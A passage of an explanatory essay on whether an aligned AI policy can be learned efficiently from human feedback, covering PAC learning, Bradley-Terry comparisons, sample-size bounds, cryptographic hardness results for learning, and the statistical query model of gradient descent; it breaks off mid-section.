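# Can an aligned policy that exists be learned efficiently from feedback?

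## What it means to learn an aligned policy from feedback

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Developers train modern language models towards the intended behaviour rather than writing it down as a program. They first train a neural network to predict large amounts of text, which produces a pretrained model. They then adjust that model with feedback, which can be sample replies written by people, ratings, or judgements about which of two replies is better.

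Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation a learning task requires, can help determine when such a procedure can succeed. Even if a system that behaves just as people want exists and has a fairly short description, people may not be able to find it. A safe's combination is also short, but a thief who doesn't know it may have to try every possibility. The theory of when a learner faces this kind of search dates from the 1980s, and researchers now apply it directly to language models.

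### Policies and disapproval

A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that maps an input to an action. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the action is a reply. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the whole reply as a single action and describe a policy π by π(y | x), the probability that it gives reply y to prompt x. A policy class is the set of policies a learner chooses from, such as all those a network can produce as its weights vary.

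Let r(x, y) equal 1 if the intended standard accepts reply y to prompt x, and 0 if it does not. Let D be the probability distribution from which prompts come. The expected disapproval of π is then

L(π) = Pr[ r(x, y) = 0 ], where x comes from D and y from π(· | x).

A policy is aligned at level ε if L(π) ≤ ε. For a policy that always gives the same reply to the same prompt, L(π) is the fraction of prompts it handles badly. Joshi and colleagues use the complement of L(π), the expected reward, which they call the policy's value. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses nearly the same criterion, requiring that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner end up with a system whose chance of giving a bad reply is at most ε.

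This definition takes the standard r as given, which is a strong assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) point out in *Alignment via Generalization* that a low expected loss on one stated objective does not establish that the system meets the aim behind it. They propose a framework, Aligned-PAC, that scores a policy on many separate requirements. But even when the standard is beyond dispute, a learner still has to find a policy that meets it.

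Feedback is any signal about r. A demonstration is a prompt with one acceptable reply. A label gives the value of r for a reply, and a comparison records which of two replies someone prefers. Sometimes the learner can also choose the inputs it gets feedback on.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Claims that alignment "can" or "cannot" be learned often run together four different questions:

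- Does an aligned policy exist?
- Is it compact, meaning that a number of bits polynomial in the size of the problem is enough to describe it?
- Does the feedback identify it?
- Can a learner find it in polynomial time?

An aligned policy may fail to exist for reasons unrelated to learning. People disagree, so someone has to decide whose approval counts, and the training method can determine this without anyone having chosen the result. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the usual way of learning from comparisons merges people's preferences much as the Borda rule does, a voting method that gives an option points for every rival a voter ranks below it. Other standards may require more computation than any machine can supply. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines problems that consequentialist, deontological and virtue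 ethics pose for an agent, finds most of them intractable, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. That conclusion concerns perfect compliance, so it leaves room for a policy that does well on all but a fraction ε of the inputs it actually meets.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence on compactness. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score on it. The program can use a pretrained model's weights, which don't count toward its length. On mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, the researchers find that programs as small as 151 kilobytes bring some models to strong performance on some of the tasks, and that adaptation often takes only a few kilobytes. These tasks have a scoring rule,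 and the researchers prefer the word "adapted" to "aligned". Still, the result makes it reasonable to suppose that a good policy could be a short addition to an existing model. It tells us little about how hard that addition is to find, because the measure leaves out the procedure that produced the program.

Feedback identifies an aligned policy if a learner with unlimited computing power could use that feedback to find one. Even such a learner can fail if it has too little data or the wrong kind. For example, if the annotators never see the prompts on which two candidate policies differ, no amount of computation will distinguish the two policies.

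Even if an aligned policy exists and is compact, a learner still has to find it, and the dispute over learnable alignment is mostly about whether it can do so efficiently from the feedback that people are able to give. Computer scientists treat an algorithm as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. Exhaustive search usually takes longer than that. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar that has 30 ingredients. A customer who imagined every possible combination, at one a second, would need about 34 years, and each further ingredient would double the time.

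### PAC learning

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the standard framework for such questions. Valiant studied which concepts a machine could learn, without explicit programming, in a polynomial number of steps. The learner receives random examples and can query an "oracle", which Valiant notes may be a human expert. The framework later became known as PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes its modern form. The learner receives independent random inputs with their correct labels and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. It must do this for every target in the class and every distribution of inputs, and it is tested on the same distribution that supplied its training examples. The learner is efficient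 if the time and data it needs are polynomial in the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

PAC theory mostly deals with yes-or-no functions. A convenient example is a policy that only decides whether to answer or decline a request.

In the realizable setting, some member of the class labels every input correctly. The agnostic setting does not assume this. The labels can be arbitrary and even contradict each other, and the learner only has to come within ε of the lowest error that any member of the class achieves. Human feedback is nearly always agnostic in this sense. Agnostic learning is also much harder, and Servedio lists only a few, fairly simple classes with a known efficient algorithm that works on all distributions.

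A proper learner must output a member of the class it is learning, while an improper learner may output anything that it can evaluate quickly. This difference can determine whether a task is feasible. Take rules of the form "answer if all of these conditions hold, or all of those, or all of a third set". Finding a rule of that form is hard, because a fast proper learner could be used to determine whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match, a problem with no known fast solution. But every such rule can be rewritten as a list of short either-or requirements that must all be met, and an efficient algorithm learns rules in that format. Someone who wants an aligned policy doesn't need it in a particular format, so hardness results that apply only to proper learning are weak grounds for pessimism about alignment.

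The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class is, even if the class is infinite. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can produce every possible assignment of yes and no to those inputs. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Intervals on a line can shatter two points but never three, because no interval contains the outer two and misses the middle one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues therefore give intervals a VC dimension of 2 in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*.

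### How a comparison becomes a label

Much of the feedback for language models comes as comparisons, which do not look like the labelled examples of PAC theory. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, spell out the translation. An annotator reads a prompt x and two replies, y₀ and y₁, and picks one. The data set records a 1 if y₁ wins and a 0 otherwise. The theory then treats that record as the toss of a biased coin. Each reply has a hidden numerical score s(x, y), and the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, fixes the bias:

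Pr[ y₁ preferred to y₀ | x ] = exp(s(x, y₁)) / ( exp(s(x, y₀)) + exp(s(x, y₁)) ).

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Only the difference between the scores affects these probabilities, so adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt does not change them. Comparisons therefore cannot show whether even the best available reply is good, and more computing power does not remove this limit on what feedback can identify.

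Developers use many such records to fit a reward model, a function that predicts the scores. They choose the function under which the recorded choices are most probable. They then train the policy to earn high predicted scores, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the initial model.

The model assumes that the labels are noisy. If the better reply's score is higher by 1, even a perfect scorer disagrees with 27% of the annotators' choices, so usually no scoring function agrees with every record. How hard the fitting is computationally depends on the class of scoring functions. Zhu and colleagues assume that the score is a weighted sum of known features, which in practice the pretrained network supplies. The fit is then a form of logistic regression, which computers handle routinely. Without good features, the learner has to find those too, and no comparable guarantee covers that search.

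### Enough data, and too many candidates

To see how much feedback a learner would need with unlimited computation, consider a class of 2^N deterministic policies, each with an N-bit description, and suppose that one of them is perfect. Suppose also that the examples are clean, meaning that each one is enough to determine whether any policy in the class acts acceptably on that input. For answer-or-decline policies, a prompt with its correct label is enough. The learner collects m independent examples, discards every policy that fails on any of them, and outputs any policy that remains.

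Consider one bad policy, with disapproval above ε. It passes a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class contains at most 2^N bad policies, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 2^N · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ ( N ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / ε.

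That many clean examples are enough for any distribution of inputs. The number depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, which is the length of the description.

For a policy of one kilobyte, N = 8,000. With ε = δ = 0.01, the numerator is 5,545 + 4.6, and the bound is about 555,000 examples, which would be a large but conceivable annotation project. At the 151 kilobytes that Vergara-Browne and colleagues report, the same formula gives about 83 million examples. Counting all the bits in a network with seven billion 32-bit parameters would give more than 15 trillion. It therefore matters a great deal whether the aligned policy is compact relative to an already trained model.

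In the agnostic setting, which drops the requirement of clean examples, a similar argument, with Hoeffding's inequality in place of the (1 − ε)^m step, shows that 2(N ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/ε² examples are enough to get within ε of the best policy in the class. This bound is still polynomial, though for the one-kilobyte policy it is about 111 million examples, 200 times as many as with clean ones. Learning from demonstrations is difficult for a different reason, which is that a prompt may have millions of good replies and a demonstration shows only one. Joshi and colleagues prove that the usual method, fitting the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable, can then fail to learn. They also give a learner that succeeds when the demonstrator is always right, using a number of demonstrations proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions.

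Even a better argument could not reduce these figures indefinitely. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that any learner that works for all distributions needs a number of examples at least proportional to the VC dimension divided by ε. For a class of 2^N policies, the VC dimension can be as large as N, though it is often smaller.

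The amount of data needed is therefore feasible, but a learner that literally throws out every policy that fails has to test 2^8000 policies, a number with 2,409 digits. A machine that had tested a billion billion policies every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36. The general form of Joshi and colleagues' learner has the same problem, because it keeps a running weight for every candidate reward function.

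A search can be feasible even when the class of possible policies is huge. Suppose that 5,047 yes-or-no attributes describe each request, and that the right policy answers exactly when certain attributes are present and certain others absent. There are 3^5047 such rules, or about 2^8000. Valiant's paper contains a fast method for learning this kind of rule. In the version that Servedio describes, the learner starts with an impossible rule that requires every attribute to be both present and absent. Each time an example shows a request that deserves an answer, the learner removes the requirements that the request violates. It never removes a genuine requirement, so the final rule agrees with the whole sample. The structure of the rules lets the learner eliminate a vast number of candidates at once. With 555,000 examples, the method needs fewer than six billion elementary checks, which take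 an ordinary computer seconds or minutes.

For other classes, nobody knows such a shortcut. Servedio notes that a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn any function that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, if the learner may take exponential time. Blumer and colleagues show that, for proper learning of yes-or-no functions, a family of classes is efficiently learnable if and only if two conditions hold: the logarithm of the class size grows polynomially, and a polynomial-time algorithm, possibly a randomised one, can find a member that fits any given sample. A compact aligned policy meets the first condition, but its compactness does not determine whether such an algorithm exists.

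Researchers draw three conclusions from the fact that having enough data to identify an aligned policy doesn't guarantee a feasible search for it. One is that a compact aligned policy may exist that no efficient learner can find. Valiant observed in 1984 that a good cipher is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to learn. A second is that feedback is a tighter limit than computation. Hanneke and colleagues, for example, use a quantity called the alignment dimension to determine which classes of reward functions are learnable, and their definition puts no bound on running time. The third is that the hardness proofs concern worst cases that don't arise with real data and practical training. Proponents of the three views disagree about whether a pretrained model already gives good replies enough probability (its coverage) to make the search short, and whether more detailed feedback,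 such as the intermediate steps of a solution, removes the hardness. They also disagree about how much a low average error is worth when the rare failures do the most harm, and about what the record of current language models shows.

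## The case that a policy can exist and still be infeasible to find

The case for the negative view builds on Valiant's observation about ciphers by making a cipher the standard a policy must meet. The standard is artificial, but the learner has everything one might hope would make learning easy, including perfect feedback.

### A standard with a secret key

The argument uses a pseudorandom function, which is a family of functions F_k, one for each secret key k. Here each value F_k(x) is a single bit, and anyone with the key can compute it quickly. An observer without the key can ask for the function's value at any inputs, but cannot tell in polynomial time whether the answers come from F_k, with k chosen at random, or from a table of random bits.

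Suppose an assistant can give one of two replies, A or B, to each prompt x. Only A is acceptable if F_k(x) = 0, and only B is acceptable if F_k(x) = 1. The key k and each prompt x are random 128-bit strings.

A policy that computes F_k(x) and replies accordingly has L(π) = 0, so an aligned policy exists. It is also compact, since the key takes up 16 bytes and a program for AES, a standard cipher that works in practice as a pseudorandom function, adds a few kilobytes. Every label is correct, and the annotators never disagree. By the bound for clean examples, about 9,300 samples suffice for 2^128 candidate keys at ε = δ = 0.01. Far fewer should be enough, because a wrong key should agree with the right one on only about half of all prompts. After 135 examples, the expected number of wrong keys that still fit is 2^128 / 2^135, which is below 0.01.

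A learner with unlimited computing power would try every key, but a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to do so.

That exhaustive search is slow does not mean that every method is slow. For that, suppose that someone has an efficient learner which, after seeing 10,000 random prompts with their correct replies, outputs a policy that picks the right reply to 60% of fresh prompts. Then take a box that contains either F_k or a table of coin tosses, and do the following:

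1. Draw 10,000 random prompts, ask the box for its value on each, and give the results to the learner.
2. Draw 1,000 fresh prompts and compare the learner's policy with the box.
3. Announce "pseudorandom" if the two agree at least 550 times.

If the box holds F_k, they agree about 600 times. If it holds a table of coin tosses, its values on fresh prompts are independent of everything the learner saw, so any policy agrees about 500 times, and the chance of reaching 550 is below one in a thousand. (A fresh prompt could repeat an old one, but with 2^128 possible prompts this practically never happens.) The learner therefore gives us a fast test for telling F_k from random values. By the definition of a pseudorandom function, no such test exists, so no such learner exists either.

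The test also works when a policy's edge over chance is smaller, but it needs more fresh prompts. Detecting a policy that is right 51% of the time takes about 100,000. The number grows as one over the square of the edge, so it stays polynomial as long as the edge shrinks only polynomially. For nearly every key, then, no efficient learner does noticeably better than random guessing.

The proof doesn't depend on the learner's internal workings or the form of its output, so improper learning, which makes the three-part "or" rules easy to learn, doesn't help here. The proof applies equally to a neural network, a decision tree or any other program that makes predictions.

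Changing the form of the feedback doesn't help much either. An annotator who compares A with B reveals exactly the bit F_k(x), and so does a demonstration. Noise doesn't make the problem easier, because a learner that could learn from noisy Bradley-Terry comparisons could also learn from perfect labels by randomly flipping some of them first. The same argument applies to ratings and to any other signal that the learner could compute quickly from the prompt and the correct bit.

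The argument still holds if the learner chooses its own prompts, because the definition lets the observer query the function wherever it likes. Even a learner that picks each prompt based on all previous answers cannot predict the answers to prompts it has not tried. The argument does not cover feedback that reveals the key or the intermediate steps of the computation.

### Where pseudorandom functions come from

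Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, built pseudorandom functions from pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator G is a fast procedure that stretches a random n-bit seed into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. To evaluate the function, one starts with a random n-bit key and applies G once for each input bit, keeping the left half of the output if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. Each half kept becomes the seed for the next step, so the input 011 means keeping the left half, then the right, then the right again. The last half kept is the function's value, and its first bit can serve as the label. Evaluating an n-bit input takes only n applications of G, even though the full tree of possible paths has 2^n leaves.

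The proof of security replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time from the top, until every leaf is random. An observer who could distinguish the original function from the final one would have to detect one of these n replacements, and could therefore distinguish the output of G from random bits.

Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed that a generator of this kind can be built from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. The two-reply example therefore relies on about the weakest assumption possible in cryptography. If one-way functions exist, polynomial-size circuits are infeasible to learn, even when prompts are uniformly random and the learner can choose its queries.

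Polynomial-size circuits can express any policy that is practical to run, so the result is general. It is also easy to dismiss, because aligned policies might all belong to a simpler subclass. Much of the research since 1986 has been on how simple a class can be and still be hard to learn.

### Lower bounds for simpler policies

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) bases its argument on public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, so anyone can make labelled examples by encrypting random messages and labelling each ciphertext with the last bit of its message. The function that maps ciphertexts to labels decrypts with the secret key and takes the last bit. Anyone with a learner that predicts these labels can read other people's messages.

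The remaining step is to make decryption simple. RSA, the best-known public-key system, decrypts a ciphertext c by raising it to a secret power d modulo a large number, which seems to need a long chain of multiplications. Anyone can compute the successive squares c, c², c⁴, c⁸ and so on in advance, so Kearns and Valiant include them in each example. Decryption then only has to multiply together the squares that match the 1s in d's binary form, which a polynomial-size formula can do. For a 2,048-bit key, each example would hold 2,048 such numbers, or about half a megabyte.

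They assume that at least one of three problems is infeasible: inverting RSA, factoring certain products of two primes, or recognising squares modulo such a product. Under this assumption, they prove that polynomial-size Boolean formulae, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits, a simple kind of neural network, are hard to learn from random examples. The result covers improper learners and learners that do only slightly better than chance. However, Angluin had shown in 1987 that a learner that can also choose inputs can learn finite automata efficiently, so whether automata can be learned efficiently depends on the kind of feedback.

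*Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Klivans and Sherstov, 2009) starts from a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A halfspace is a rule that accepts an input if a weighted sum of its attributes clears a threshold. An intersection of halfspaces accepts an input only if every one of its halfspaces does. For example, a policy might answer only requests that pass each of several scored checks.

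This argument assumes that "learning with errors" (LWE) is infeasible. Someone picks a secret list of numbers s and publishes many random lists a. With each a, they publish the sum of the products of its entries with those of s, after adding a small error and reducing modulo some q. The problem is to recover s. With q = 17, s = (3, 5) and a = (4, 7), the sum is 12 + 35 = 47, or 13 modulo 17. An error of +1 makes this 14, so the published entry is (4, 7) with 14. Without errors, two suitable entries would be enough to find s in this example using school algebra. With errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody has found an efficient method.

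Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, explains how a learner would break encryption of this kind. The sender encrypts a bit by adding up a random selection of the published entries and, if the bit is 1, adding about q/2 to the total. The holder of s decrypts it by subtracting the part that depends on s and checking whether the remainder is nearer to 0 or to q/2. An attacker can train the learner on encryptions of random bits and test it on a new one. If the published entries came from a secret s, the learner predicts well. If they were random numbers instead, the ciphertext would contain almost no information about the bit, and any predictor would be right about half the time. The learner's accuracy therefore distinguishes LWE entries from random numbers, which the assumption rules out.

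Other work relies on local pseudorandom generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few seed bits. Each example lists the seed positions that determine one output bit, and its label is that bit. The seed is the hidden part of the target. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) uses a learner to test whether labels are pseudorandom or truly random. The test trains the learner on part of the data and declares the labels pseudorandom if the learner's error on the rest is at most 0.2. On truly random labels, the expected error is one half.

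Daniely and Vardi prove a hardness result for DNF formulas, which are rules that join several "and" conditions with "or". If the number of conditions is fixed, an improper learner, which may output a rule of a different form, succeeds. If the number grows with the number of attributes, however slowly, the task becomes infeasible, assuming that local pseudorandom generators with polynomial stretch exist. An earlier proof by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz required the number of conditions to grow somewhat faster than the logarithm of the number of attributes. It relied on a different assumption, that it is hard to certify that random logical formulas have no solution.

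Vardi extends the hardness result to rules that depend on very few attributes. A κ-junta on N attributes is a rule that looks at only κ of them, and a learner can find one in time about N^κ by trying every set of κ attributes. If no algorithm solves LWE in n dimensions in time 2^o(n), then no polynomial-time learner, proper or improper, exists for κ-juntas once κ grows faster than log log N · log log log N. For a million attributes that expression is only about 9, although the result concerns growth rates and does not establish hardness at any particular N. Decision trees with at most N leaves are hard to learn under the same assumption.

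Few policies seem simpler than one that checks a few attributes. But the examples that make such a policy hard to learn look nothing like requests to an assistant. Each is an encrypted bit that Vardi expands into large tables, so that decryption has to read only a few entries. He leaves open whether such rules remain hard to learn when the attributes are uniformly random.

### NP-hardness is a different claim

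A claim that learning is "NP-hard" is usually weaker than any of this, because the proof normally applies only to proper learners, as with the three-colour puzzle.

Similar results exist for agnostic learning, and they are relevant because human feedback nearly always contains errors. In *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, Guruswami and Raghavendra prove that even if some halfspace gets 99% of the labels right, it is NP-hard to find one that gets 51% right. This proof, too, covers only learners that must output a member of the class, here a halfspace. To show that agnostic learning is also hard for improper learners, researchers have had to make assumptions about typical instances, as cryptographers do.

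The negative view can't rest on P ≠ NP alone, because that assumption means only that NP-hard problems are hard in the worst case. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) traces the connection between average-case hardness and agnostic learning. Kothari and Livni recast agnostic learning over a given distribution as the task of distinguishing labels that correlate with some rule in the class from labels that are pure noise. Hirahara and Nanashima then showed that if NP problems are easy on average, this task is feasible for any distribution that a fast program can sample from. P could therefore differ from NP while agnostic learning on realistic data is still efficient. This is why the negative view needs average-case hardness, which the cryptographic assumptions imply.

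### When the truth lies outside the class

In the two-reply example, the learner knows the class that contains the right policy. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that in alignment a learner will often lack even this knowledge. A class of hypotheses can contain the true environment only if the learner is more expressive than that environment, which it isn't when the environment includes people and other AI systems of similar or greater ability.

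They illustrate the problem using two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy comes from some class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in H, Bob's must be outside it, so at least one of them faces an opponent whose strategy they had ruled out.

Agnostic guarantees are the usual remedy, but in reinforcement learning they tend to require too much data as well as too much computation. Kosoy and Pathak study an alternative in which each hypothesis describes the environment only in part. In their "robust bandit" game, the learner repeatedly picks an option x, called an arm. The true hypothesis allows a set of outcome distributions for that arm, and an adversary picks any distribution from the set. The learner sees an outcome y and receives a reward r(x, y). Let V* be the best average reward that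 a player could guarantee who knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. The learner's regret over T rounds is

R_T = T · V* − E[ total reward ].

A polynomial-time learner can achieve regret that grows roughly as √T when three conditions hold. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome (with a technical condition on how the solutions meet the ball). No learner can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, so the average regret is about a thousandth of a point per round, ignoring factors such as the dimension.

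The learner keeps an ellipsoid of combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible. It picks the arm with the best guaranteed reward, allowing for outcomes outside the ellipsoid at a penalty, and plays it until the average outcome is too far outside. It then enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement at least doubles a certain determinant, so there can be only about log T enlargements. Picking the arm is the difficult step, but convex duality turns it into a quadratic problem with a fixed number of constraints, which can be solved in polynomial time.

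Any one of three small changes makes the problem NP-hard: the outcomes fill a simplex (the set of all mixtures of finitely many pure outcomes) instead of a ball, the arms fill a general polytope, or the equations contain products of three unknowns instead of two. In each case planning is hard, so even someone who knows the true hypothesis cannot quickly find the best arm. In another example, planning is easy but learning is still hard, so a fast planner is not enough to make learning fast in general. However, a standard algorithm still works efficiently if the arms fill a simplex and the outcomes fill a ball.

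The game gives the learner its reward function and leaves only the environment to discover, so its border between feasible and infeasible problems may not be the border for alignment. An unknown human standard can enter only through the outcomes, for instance if the outcome is a rating. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step. It adds evidence to the negative case by showing that, outside the realizable setting, feasible and infeasible problems can look almost identical.

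### Predicting well and acting well

Even when a reward model predicts human scores accurately, a good policy may still be hard to find. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) gave the first cryptographic evidence that finding a good policy can be harder than prediction in reinforcement learning, where an agent takes a series of actions and each one affects what it sees next.

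The environments have a small number of hidden states. The agent sees only a rich observation, such as an image, which an unknown decoding function maps to a state. The prediction task is to use labelled observations to estimate a number that depends on the hidden state. The exploration task is to find a set of policies that together reach every reachable state.

For any constant C, however large, Golowich and colleagues construct a family of environments in which exploration takes at least (H·A·S·log|Φ|)^C times as long as prediction. H is the length of an episode, A the number of actions, S the number of hidden states and Φ the class of decoding functions. They assume that, as the noise rate approaches one half, the time needed to learn noisy parities grows faster than any polynomial in 1/(1/2 − noise rate). Noisy parities are labels that indicate whether an odd number of hidden bits equal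 1, but are sometimes flipped.

They also prove that an agent given a perfect, instant solver for the prediction task still has no efficient way to maximise reward in general, assuming a cryptographic object closely related to pseudorandom functions exists. This seems to me more telling than a plain hardness result because it assumes prediction, which deep learning does well, is already solved and shows that maximising reward is still hard. The result applies to agents that have to explore through many steps from scratch. Several special cases do reduce efficiently to prediction, and a pretrained model that already gives good replies some probability is not starting from scratch.

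### The assumptions in December 2026

None of these hardness assumptions has a proof, and during 2026 AI systems overturned or weakened several neighbouring ones.

In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a 1999 conjecture that 3SAT, the standard problem of satisfying many short logical conditions at once, takes exponential time. Anthropic refuted it too. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new algorithms' running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n) on n variables, so the exponent is only slightly smaller than n. The paper shows that many lower bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents under an older hypothesis from 1990, including the bound for colouring a network with three colours, the problem behind the hardness of properly learning three-part rules. The refutations have no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's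 claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

P ≠ NP is unaffected, so the NP-hardness results stand. The cryptographic lower bounds do not depend on ETH, but a similarly slight speed-up for LWE would refute the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, which excludes every 2^o(n) algorithm for that problem. His weaker assumption would survive, because it excludes only algorithms that take time 2^O(n^β) for a single β between one half and one. The weaker assumption still implies that decision trees with N leaves are infeasible to learn.

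In November, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the algorithm exploits structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes encryption faster. It has an advantage only at sizes far larger than those in use. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for the attack to work on the smallest standard parameters.

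The learning results of Klivans and Sherstov and of Vardi use plain LWE, where the published lists are uniformly random and have no such structure. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better classical or quantum attacks on mainstream unstructured systems, and that other findings in the same collection strengthen those systems' foundations. The lattice lower bounds for learning are therefore, if anything, slightly more secure than they were in October.

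Then, on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm, but said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Older public-key systems are therefore the most likely candidates, though this is a guess. RSA with 2,048-bit keys is apparently not broken, according to a Financial Times report relayed in bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

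Of the lower bounds above, only the one by Kearns and Valiant could be affected, and only if the weakness concerns RSA or factoring. The news about 2,048-bit keys doesn't settle this either way. Their result assumes that no attack runs in time polynomial in the key length, and such an attack could exist but still be too slow for keys of today's size. Even if factoring turned out to be easy, most of their conclusions would still follow from other assumptions. A polynomial-size formula can evaluate an intersection of halfspaces, so the LWE assumption implies that formulae are hard to learn as well, and Vardi notes that hardness for DNF formulas carries over to finite automata.

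The two-reply example does not depend on any of these public-key systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented a new attack on AES, but only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. If AES were broken, another pseudorandom function could replace it. In a remark published by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green raised the possibility that we live in "Minicrypt", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world with one-way functions but no public-key encryption. In Minicrypt, the lower bounds from RSA and LWE would both fail, but the two-reply example would still work. Ruling out the example would require showing that one-way functions do not exist, which would end nearly all of cryptography.

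### From one hard standard to all standards

If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can find every compact aligned policy that truthful feedback identifies. One family of counterexamples is enough to refute the general claim. A guarantee therefore requires a premise beyond the policy's existence, which could restrict the standards people can hold, the prompts that arise, the model that training starts from, or the feedback people give.

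The counterexample doesn't show how often hard standards occur. Cipher designers work to remove every regularity, so that changing one bit of the input changes each output bit about half the time, whereas people mostly judge a question and its paraphrase alike. Nobody has shown that human judgements contain anything like a hidden key. Even if a standard does contain a cipher, a learner may still find an aligned policy. If the cipher decides which of two replies is right on 1% of prompts and the rest are easy, a policy that guesses at random on that 1% has a disapproval of 0.5%, so it is aligned at ε = 0.01.

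## What statistical queries imply for training by gradient descent

The cipher argument covers every efficient learner, so it relies on an unproven assumption and a very artificial standard. But developers train language models with a single family of methods, gradient descent. A program repeatedly computes how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the average loss on some data, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For methods like this, researchers can prove lower bounds without any cryptographic assumption. The standards that these methods can't learn efficiently are also much simpler than a cipher, and one of them can be learned with school algebra.

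### Learning from averages

Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model in 1993. In this model, the learner never sees an individual example. It chooses a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance τ. An oracle then returns some number v that satisfies

| v − E[ q(x, y) ] | ≤ τ,

where E is the average over the data. For example, the learner might ask how often a request both mentions a medicine and deserves an answer. If the true figure is 12% and the tolerance is 1%, the oracle may return anything from 11% to 13%, including whichever value helps the learner least.

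Reyzin (2020), in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms*, calls a statistical query (SQ) learner efficient if the number of queries, 1/τ and the time to evaluate each query are all polynomial. Anyone with real examples can simulate the oracle accurately enough by averaging each query over roughly 1/τ² of them (times a logarithmic factor). Every class that is efficiently SQ learnable is therefore also efficiently PAC learnable.

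According to *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Clique* (2012), Kearns mainly wanted a simple way to design algorithms that tolerate wrong labels. Suppose annotators flip 20% of labels at random, and some rule agrees with the true label 70% of the time. It agrees with the recorded label 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A learner that knows the noise rate can recover the true figure as (0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.7. The same correction works for any query, so every efficient SQ learner can be adapted to tolerate random label noise.

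Most machine learning methods fit the statistical query (SQ) model. Reyzin lists gradient descent, support vector machines, convex optimisation, simulated annealing and principal component analysis among the methods that have an SQ version. The few known exceptions are mainly variants of Gaussian elimination, hashing and bucketing.

### A gradient is a list of averages

Let f_w be a network with weights w, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. The gradient of the average loss L has one entry for each weight w_j:

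∂L/∂w_j = E[ ∂ℓ(f_w(x), y) / ∂w_j ].

The quantity in brackets depends on a single example, so each entry is the answer to one statistical query. Training a network with p weights for T steps therefore takes T·p queries.

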